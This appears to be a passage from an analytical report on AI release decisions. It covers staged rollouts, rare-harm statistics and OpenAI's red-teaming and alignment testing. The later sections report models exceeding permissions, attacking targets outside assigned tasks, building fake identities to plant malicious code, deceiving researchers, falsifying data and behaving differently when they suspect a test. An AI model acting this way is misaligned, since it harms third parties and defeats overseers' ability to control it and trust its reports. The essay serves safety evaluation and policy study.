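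OpenAI replies that it doesn't plan to release everything to everyone. If a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit the model to trusted users or constrained settings, or release only tools that the model had helped to develop. This partly answers Chaudhry but does little to answer Brundage, because OpenAI would still decide for itself when the risks had become unacceptable.

### Proof of safety before release

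The opposing view is that developers should carry the burden of proof. *Taking control* (2023) argues that companies should have to demonstrate the safety of critical AI systems by verifiable criteria before building them or offering them to the public. It compares building these systems to other dangerous experiments, which society expects people to justify in advance. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that a regulator set limits for certain risks and that developers show they stay below them. Their evidence would cover both the model and the company's information security, safety culture and emergency readiness. Some proposed laws would require official approval before release.

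The case for waiting is moral as well as practical. An early release can harm people who never agreed to take part in a trial, and a company can't undo a suicide or a fraud by withdrawing the chatbot.

Irreversible harm also weakens Gans's case for early use. In his model, if people can't stop using AI once they start, full adoption from the start is best only when μ is below b/((1 + δ)d − δb). With the same illustrative numbers, this limit falls from 49% to 21%. Just above the lower limit, partial adoption is best.

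In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy that can switch to a new technology one industry at a time. A disaster may reveal that the technology is harmful, and some industries that have adopted it may then be unable to go back. They suggest that schools, for instance, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students. Each month without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. If potential damage is large and grows with the technology's power, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly, because a disaster would do more harm and a short delay would sacrifice relatively little benefit.

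These two models differ mainly in how they assume people learn about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge arrives with time, however few people use the technology. Gans assumes that it arrives only through use, and shows that the case for hurrying depends on this assumption. Which assumption fits chatbots probably depends on the harm. Experts can check in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives useful instructions for making a poison, but they can't easily reproduce what months of daily conversation do to a lonely teenager. Neither economic model describes a single product launch, so a company can't use either one to work out how many weeks to wait.

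*Taking control* concedes the most awkward objection to its proposal, which is that AI experts don't know how to show affirmative safety. If nobody can meet the standard, requiring it amounts to a ban. One reply is that developers need a good argument, not a mathematical proof. *Safety Cases* (2024) borrows a method from six British industries, a structured argument for why a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. A developer might argue that the model can't do the harm, that controls would stop it, that the model is trustworthy, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to promise not to release future generations of models until such a case has passed internal review, and to keep updating the case after release.

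This standard is reasonable, but an internal review lets a company judge its own argument. "Unlikely" also has to mean some number, and for a product with a billion users, that number may be too small for any ordinary test to confirm.

### Limited release first

A company can also start with few users and add more if nothing goes wrong. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend this because it gives the company more time to find problems, and fewer people are hurt before it finds them. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans similarly calls for small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. A limited release may also suit people who want proof of safety before release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that requiring developers to demonstrate safety could encourage them to release models in phases, presumably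 because it is easier to argue that a small trial is safe.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports this approach with the case of a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole job instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI concluded that iterative deployment works. The users were its own employees, though, so the episode shows the value of real use but not that the public needed to take part.

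A drawback of limited release is that the first users may not resemble later ones. Vetted organisations include few teenagers in distress and probably few fraudsters. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that a developer who picks the early users may be accused of favouritism, and that auditors may fear losing access if they share unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board choose the early users. A company can also pick ordinary users at random. They would resemble later users more closely than a board's choices would, but they would bear the risk without having volunteered.

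Limited release also takes time to work. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A company that widens access after three days will catch crashes and obvious blunders, but it won't have had time to do much of that research.

### Competition

Whichever of these positions a company holds, it may still test less than it thinks it should. If another month of testing would prevent some harm, the company would bear the full cost of the delay, including the loss of customers to a rival, but much of the benefit would go to the people who would otherwise have been hurt. Losing those customers matters much less to society than to the company, because they still get a chatbot from someone else. If every company had to wait, none would lose customers this way, and each might be happy to test for longer.

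Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar result for whole industries. Firms adopt a risky technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage it causes. In their model, a tax that varies by industry could correct this. Where such a tax isn't possible, a government may still improve outcomes by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the risks of deployment. In 2026, its *Built for broad benefit* called for an organisation that could help the world slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. A company has more reason to want such an organisation if it would lose a lot by slowing down on its own.

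Competition can also encourage care, because a bad launch hurts the company. Google was ridiculed worldwide over Gemini's pictures and had good reason to avoid a repeat. But this pressure works only on failures that customers can see. It does little about an overly flattering chatbot that its users enjoy, so it may lead companies to test more thoroughly for failures that would embarrass them than for failures that would cause harm.

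### What a clean test shows

Suppose a harm occurs in a share p of conversations, and a company runs n test conversations that resemble real use and are independent of one another. Each test misses the harm with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.

A company that has seen no failures can turn this round and ask how large p could still be. By convention, it looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So np is about 3, and the company can say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about

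3/n.

Ten thousand clean tests therefore still leave room for a harm in one conversation in 3,300.

Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in a million, and a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. Ten thousand tests before release would have a 99% chance of missing the harm, which would then occur about 100 times a day after a full release. To rule out a harm this common, the company would have needed 3 million tests in which the harm never appeared.

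A rollout to 1% of traffic covers a million conversations a day, so three days should yield about three cases on average, with a 5% chance of none. If users and monitoring systems catch only one case in ten, the company has a 74% chance of detecting none in those three days, and it may widen access because it believes there is no problem.

Testers can improve their chances of finding a rare harm by choosing difficult prompts. If ordinary prompts cause the harm once in a million times and the testers' prompts are a thousand times more likely to cause it, 10,000 tests should produce about ten failures. But those failures don't tell the company how often the harm will happen in real use, unless it knows how much harder the prompts were. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by feeding the openings of real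 ChatGPT conversations to a new model and examining its next replies. Their samples are far larger than most test sets, but they warn that a million conversations would probably not reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million; the chance of missing it is about 90%.

### Harm before correction

The expected number of cases before a company fixes a problem is

p × N × T,

where N is the number of conversations a day and T is the number of days until the fix. For the total harm, multiply by the average harm per case. T includes the time it takes to notice the problem, find its cause and get the fix to users. At equal p and N, Apple's 56-day delay over its news summaries would allow 56 times as many cases as Google's one-day delay over Gemini's pictures.

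Those who want proof of safety before release are trying to make harm unlikely in any given conversation. A limited release reduces the number of people exposed. Iterative deployment relies on the company fixing problems quickly, so it is hard to defend for a company that responds slowly.

The next example continues with the same illustrative numbers and assumes the company recognises the problem at the third case, then takes two more days to withdraw the new version.

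| | Everyone at once | 1% of traffic first |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 100 million | 1 million |
| Cases a day | 100 | 1 |
| Average wait for the third case | 43 minutes | 3 days |
| Further cases before withdrawal | 200 | 2 |
| Total cases | 203 | 5 |

The company needs three cases to recognise the problem whether it starts small or releases to everyone at once. Starting small protects the people who would otherwise be harmed after the company recognises the problem but before it withdraws the new version, so it helps most when a company is slow to act. But it also means 99% of the traffic gets the new version at least three days later.

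Starting small works less well for rarer harms. If a harm occurs once in 100 million conversations, the 1% rollout would take 300 days on average to produce three cases, while a full release would take three days. Supporters of early release are right that some problems show up only at full scale. The company can reasonably accept finding a mild harm that late, but it should not rely on counting cases to find a harm that could be catastrophic the first time it occurs.

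### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula treats p as fixed, but people who search for weaknesses can raise it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models without any jailbreak. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer, but 74% drew at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. Innocent-looking changes to the wording of one question about spreading xenophobia also raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to nearly one in five.

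If each attempt to get around a chatbot's safeguards has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a user who makes a thousand independent attempts will succeed at least once 63% of the time. The user can then post the prompt that worked for others to copy. The success rate that a company measured in the first three days of a rollout will then be far too low.

Some harms take weeks to appear. If one takes 30 days, T is at least 30, and in the full-release example about 3,000 cases will have begun before anyone can see the first. A short rollout will miss these harms and make the chatbot look safer than it is. Counting single conversations may also miss emotional dependence, which can grow over hundreds of conversations that each look harmless.

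Victims who don't use the chatbot have no button for reporting a problem. The BBC could get Apple's attention when it complained, but a private person whose face appears in a fake picture may never learn which chatbot made it, or that the picture exists. A company that relies on its users' reports will therefore count too few cases, and T may run for months.

Finally, a company can't tell how common a problem is if it isn't measuring it. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI recognised the problem only later, although the researchers showed that an automated search through replayed conversations would have found it before release. Even when they were tracking the behaviour, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for the later GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. This harm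 is minor, but a serious one could go unmeasured in the same way.

### Forecasting from a small test

The 3/n rule counts all clean tests equally, but some come much closer to failure than others. For example, a model might refuse two dangerous requests when it had a 10% chance of answering the first and a one-in-a-billion chance of answering the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures that haven't happened yet. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

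They begin by estimating an elicitation probability, here called q, for each test query. This is the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each q into a score,

ψ = −log(−log q),

which rises as q rises and spreads out the very small probabilities. Then they take the ten highest scores in the test and, for each, note the share S of queries that score higher. Plotted against the score, the logarithm of S tends to fall along a straight line:

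log S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Among n queries in real use, the riskiest should score about as high as the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

(The paper prints log n − b, but its previous line gives a plus sign.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel.

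Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log q by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of drawing a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The line predicts about 0.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore easily produce no harmful answers and still give evidence of a risk at a larger scale.

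Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86% of these forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the average error for the riskiest query was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The method was better at predicting what share of queries would pass a chosen level of risk that was too rare to show up reliably in the test, with a typical error of six- or sevenfold. These forecasts are rough, but a tenfold error is tolerable when the alternative is a test that finds no problems and gives no estimate of the rarer risks.

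The method assumes that test queries come from the same mix as real ones and that the straight line continues far beyond the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million conversations requires a factor of 100,000. They also mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information.

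In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They used toxic prompts from WildChat and measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. A forecast can be too low when real use includes a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that the test lacks, because a line fitted to the other prompts can't reveal it. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, which worked in their experiments but changes the model itself.

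Other researchers have found ways to measure rare failures with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues push a model's internal activity towards harmful answers, then correct mathematically for the push. They can estimate a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer from 500 samples. However, their method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a hosted chatbot. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) exaggerate the failures that safety training had made rare and then extrapolate back. Their estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate in 37 of 41 cases, and they estimated rates of about one in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled answers.

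Forecasting may be most useful during a staged rollout. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small beta, and monitoring the highest elicitation probability in live use to judge how much longer a release can safely continue. Expanding from 1% of traffic to all of it multiplies daily conversations by 100, the same ratio as between their 900 and 90,000 queries. The forecast would still depend on who the first users were. One based on a random 1% of the public would work well until people learned to look for weaknesses, while one based on invited testers or paying subscribers could be misleading from the first day.

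## Tests before release

Developers run several kinds of test before a launch, each to find out something different. The results also depend on whether testers leave on the safeguards around the model, such as classifiers. Testing with the safeguards off shows how the model would behave if every filter failed, while testing with them on shows something closer to what a user would see. The table describes practice at OpenAI, whose system cards are detailed enough to follow it. Alignment tests, in the fifth row, check whether a model working on its own stays within the limits people have set and reports honestly on what it did.

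| Kind of test | Who runs it | Safeguards around the model | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | The developer, with a model as grader | Usually off | No fixed rule; the developer weighs the scores |
| Human red teaming | Staff and outside experts | Off or on, depending on the round | No fixed rule; it usually leads to fixes |
| Automated red teaming | The developer or a specialist firm | Off in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests | No fixed rule; it usually leads to fixes |
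| Dangerous-capability tests | The developer and specialist firms | Off, sometimes with a model trained not to refuse | Yes, until the developer judges its safeguards sufficient |
| Alignment tests | The developer and outside bodies | Mostly off | Yes; OpenAI requires a pass before staff can use its strongest models |
| Other tests by outside bodies | Government institutes, nonprofits and firms | Usually off | No; the developer decides |

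### How the tests work

To build a question set, a developer collects prompts that its models have handled badly in real use, or writes new ones from its safety policies. The new model answers them, a second model grades each answer against the policy, and the score is the share of answers that pass. OpenAI built its main sets for GPT-6 Astra from difficult real conversations because its models had scored almost perfectly on some older, easier sets. It tested the model without filters, so the scores reflect the model's own answers. A model that refused everything would score very well, so OpenAI separately measures how often the model turns down harmless requests.

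Using a model to grade answers is cheap enough to repeat for every new version of a chatbot, but the scoring rules can reward the wrong thing. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, longer answers tend to earn more points because they have more chances to match an item on the grader's list. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length, which lowered Astra's score on the version for clinicians from 68.2 to 64.7.

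Human red-teamers can look for problems that nobody has listed. The developer gives them a working version of the model and some areas to explore, and they report what they got it to do. The developer can't tell from one alarming answer how often the problem occurs, so it often turns such findings into sets of test questions.

In automated red teaming, a second model attacks the model being tested. OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, writes jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the simpler tests, OpenAI replays a fixed collection of attacks. In the harder ones, the attacker adapts its approach to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. Because a model might learn only to recognise the attacker it trained against, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker it had not used in training.

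Test results depend heavily on the attacker. Astra withstood 99.79% of the prompt injections in OpenAI's test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a security firm, tried 1,810 attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Allowing 15 attempts explains part of the difference from OpenAI's figure, and Gray Swan had also picked its attacks from public contests. Attackers also keep improving. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

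Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do, whether or not it would agree to. Refusals interfere with these tests by making a model look less capable than it is. Astra correctly answered 63% of a set of questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the expert level of 80%. For the most severe biological risks, OpenAI also tests a version of the model that it has trained not to refuse.

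Only these tests and the alignment tests can formally stop a release at OpenAI, and the rule has become more complicated since 2024. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, its policy on catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, barred it from deploying a model rated "high" until safeguards had lowered the rating to "medium". OpenAI released Astra with ratings of "Critical", the top level, for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI must still add safeguards after a worrying test result, but it also decides whether they are sufficient.

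### What red-teamers heard in GPT-4o

Outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o in four phases in 2024. They used an internal tool in the first three phases and the iPhone app, as a customer would, in the last.

| Phase | Red-teamers | Version of the model | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | With early safeguards; could also take in images | Single and longer |
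| 3 | 65 | With improved safeguards; could also produce images | Longer |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, with audio and video input | Longer, in real time |

During red teaming, an OpenAI model occasionally began to speak in the user's voice without being asked. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses this as an example of how a red-teaming discovery leads to a safeguard and a repeatable test. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier that guarded against this caught every meaningful change of voice, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. OpenAI didn't report how many recordings it tested, so readers can't work out how often the classifier might still miss a change.

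Other voice problems concerned what the model might infer about a speaker. OpenAI wanted it to refuse to identify people by their voices, but to recognise a famous quotation whoever was speaking. An early version correctly refused 83% of the time and the released one 98%. Correct answers to the permitted requests rose from 70% to 83%. The model was also supposed to refuse to guess traits such as intelligence, but to answer cautiously about traits such as accent. The released version responded correctly to these questions 84% of the time, up from 60%.

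OpenAI also tested whether the safety training for text carried over to speech. It converted its text prompts into synthetic speech and graded a transcript of the model's spoken answers. The share of safe answers was 95% in text and 93% in audio. This method let OpenAI reuse old tests, but the company acknowledged that synthetic speech lacks many features of real calls, such as varied intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. Testers saw signs that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards. OpenAI had only anecdotal evidence of this and listed it among the problems for which its remedies were new or unfinished.

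GPT-4o performed poorly at hacking in the dangerous-capability tests. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 19% of high-school-level tasks, no university-level tasks and 1% of professional-level tasks. Its "medium" rating came from persuasion by text, where its writing was more persuasive than professional writers' in three of twelve comparisons, though not overall. To test persuasion by voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people about their party preferences. Conversations with the model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person.

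Some early testers also spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these remarks seemed benign but that it needed to study how they might develop over longer periods.

### GPT-Live and the recordings of an earlier product

In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the models behind Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else. Both models can listen and speak at the same time. By then OpenAI had two years of real voice conversations to draw on. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two new question sets that OpenAI made for voice.

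The first set comes from recordings by users who had agreed to share their audio. OpenAI removed ineligible recordings and reduced the personal information in the rest. It then chose cases in which the old voice models hadn't given ideal responses, had the new models respond to them, and judged whether the responses were safe. The new models generally did as well as the old ones or better, with two exceptions. GPT-Live-1's score on emotional reliance, the category for unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, fell from 0.88 to 0.82, and the mini model's score on sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95. OpenAI noted that neither drop was statistically significant.

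The new model may still have been worse. If the scores are shares of safe answers, unsafe ones rose from 12% to 18% of the emotional-reliance set, an increase of half. By a simple calculation that treats the two models' answers as separate samples, a difference of this size would need about 270 prompts per model to be significant, so the set may have been too small to settle the matter. The test used cases that the old model had handled badly, which should also tend to favor the new one, so a fall is more notable. Red-teamers had flagged emotional reliance as one of the areas needing extra work, so a larger set would have been worthwhile.

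As OpenAI points out, the scores don't measure how often the model fails in actual use either. A score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 18% of conversations about feelings go wrong, because OpenAI filled the test set with hard cases. Estimating the actual rate would require knowing how often such cases arise. An 18% failure rate on them would add about two bad conversations per 100,000 if they made up one conversation in 10,000, and about 180 if they made up one in 100.

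For the second set, OpenAI wrote prompts from its safety policies and turned them into speech, which let it cover situations too rare to turn up in a collection of recordings. The new models matched or beat the old ones in every category. OpenAI warns that success on such clear-cut prompts may not carry over to real use, where requests are more ambiguous, conversations are longer and some users persist. This warning is useful because the emotional-reliance score fell only on the real recordings.

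Red-teamers first tested a version of GPT-Live with no safety training, which gave OpenAI a baseline, then did two more rounds as the company improved the model. In all three rounds, they tested the model without its surrounding safeguards. Sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed the most work. Voice imitation had been a surprise in 2024, but GPT-Live already complied with policy on it before any safety training.

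OpenAI didn't test whether GPT-Live could help improve AI systems, because the GPT-Live models were less capable than one it had already released. GPT-Live can hand difficult work to OpenAI's stronger models, and OpenAI relied on those models' safeguards for that work. This is sensible as long as GPT-Live itself can do little. OpenAI says it will reassess the cybersecurity safeguards before it gives the voice models more tools.

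### GPT-6 Astra

Two days before the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) disclosed that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to do safety work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its training systems and expanded monitoring. It held back larger training runs for future versions for longer, and restarted one on 28 August. Before release, it also strengthened protections against hackers using Astra and against unauthorised actions by Astra itself. OpenAI didn't give an original release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed.

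In the best-known result, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI says attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. Astra also still needs other safeguards, because about one in twelve attacks got past it.

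Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. OpenAI doubted this result because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

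Company experts then had Astra try to attack a real, well-protected browser. They supervised it but suggested no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the version it had attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. This is better evidence for the "Critical" rating than any benchmark score, because the attack was new and Astra couldn't have memorized it.

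The alignment tests covered the other danger, that Astra might do harm without anyone asking it to. The table compares Astra with Sol on six of these tests.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
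| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office work, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have been trained on them. The last row comes from 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to earlier models. OpenAI replayed them much as Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations, with another model simulating the software's responses. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user had asked it to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission.

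These results are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in situations like these, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI notes that the planted-target test used only two kinds of target, in unusually difficult hacking tasks, and can't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. OpenAI later added to the system card that a lack of failures in tests doesn't prove reliability.

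In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning also showed suspicion of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This complicates the results. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or may take risks because it treats the situation as unreal. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only cases where neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

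### The release that OpenAI dropped

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after the Astra launch, OpenAI said that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had planned the release for October. People expected the model to be much better than Astra at working without help. In internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and went beyond its assigned tasks, for example by using apps without permission. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in The New York Times.

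This is the clearest public case of tests stopping a launch. It also shows that a newer model can be more capable but behave worse than the one before it, so developers need to test each new version, even a minor one, rather than rely on earlier results.

Outsiders can't tell what threshold OpenAI used. It released Astra even though that model had also sometimes exceeded its authority in tests. The difference was presumably one of degree, but the press accounts include no rates for GPT-6.1 Astra to compare with Astra's. The decision may also have been easier for OpenAI than it seems. It had released Astra on 3 September and two further GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so customers already had something new. A company with an ageing product and a rival about to launch would find the same decision much harder. OpenAI later released a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra (its system card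 is listed in the company's index, *Deployment safety*), and then GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Tests by outside bodies

Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to want a good result, but they depend on the developer for access and often get little time. Both limits have mattered in OpenAI's launches.

METR and Apollo Research, the two independent organisations that tested GPT-4o, started after OpenAI had released the text model to the public, so their findings could not have delayed that release. METR gave GPT-4o 86 tasks in programming, research and computer use and found no significant increase over GPT-4 in its ability to work alone. Apollo Research judged that GPT-4o was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means tricking its overseers in pursuit of a goal.

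OpenAI had outside evaluators test Astra before the launch. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on hacking tests by Irregular, a security firm. In tests of attacks on real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, "Elite". SecureBio, a nonprofit, found that Astra had the best scores it had seen on two tests of practical virology but did worse than Sol on another biology test.

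Apollo had a nearly finished version of Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that this might be a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Apollo let it think. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. This caution is right, and it also applies to the zero rates in OpenAI's own tests.

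The AI Security Institute got a more worrying result when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Across the tests, its methods included inventing fake identities and making useful contributions to an open-source project to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. In a post on 28 September, the institute added that Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models.

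In OpenAI's planted-target test, Astra had also faced a hacking task that was too hard and a forbidden shortcut, but it never took the shortcut, compared with a rate of 12% in the institute's test. The institute couldn't rule out that Astra attacked because it recognised the simulation, which would make the finding less alarming. Still, a developer that had run only its own test would have had no reason to investigate further.

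Such tests can also cause harm. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the institute gave models real internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. Across 122 runs of seven models, the institute found several unsanctioned actions. The most serious was an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project. The later tests of Astra used only simulated networks, which are safer but easier for a model to recognize as tests.

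On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its designers had tried to make secure, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore gives little evidence of what a member of the public could get the model to do, though it does show what the model is capable of. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their defences now, as Constantin (2026) reports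 in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also broke into the network, almost three months after that model's launch.

### Comparing developers

Comparing companies' scores doesn't show whether OpenAI tests more thoroughly than Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, because each company chooses its own prompts, policies and graders, and one that picks harder prompts will look worse. OpenAI warns that even scores from its own earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because it keeps changing these details.

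Companies' testing methods are easier to compare than their scores. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic published its rates of wrong refusals, while xAI published no safety results with Grok-2. Both launches are more than two years old, so they are not a reliable guide to what these companies do now.

Outside bodies offer a better comparison because they can give the same test to several companies' models. The AI Security Institute examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment before release, and in April 2026 it tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Soon afterwards it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute and its American counterpart also found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

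Google DeepMind expanded its research partnership with the AI Security Institute in December 2025, but no title or summary on the list mentions a test of a Gemini, Meta or Grok model by name. The institute may still have tested them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 advanced systems studied in two years, far more than the institute has written about individually. The public can therefore check outside testing much more easily for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Google, Meta and xAI.

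### What the tests miss

Long conversations remain hard to test. For Astra, OpenAI had a second model play a user in distress over many turns, with each message depending on the chatbot's last answer. This is better than a fixed script because problems can build up as they would in real life. But the score is the share of the chatbot's messages that are safe, and a single bad message can matter a great deal. If 99% of messages were safe and failures were independent, 18% of conversations with 20 replies would still contain an unsafe one. The test also doesn't capture effects on a user's life, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from friends, or what happens when someone comes back every night for six months.

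Tests also lag behind new uses. The replayed coding tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, skilled programmers working on company systems, and OpenAI uses the results mainly to gauge risk inside the company. OpenAI's customers include people who can't read the code Astra writes for them and wouldn't notice if it did something it shouldn't. An entirely new product has no earlier conversations to replay, so its developer has to guess how people will use it.

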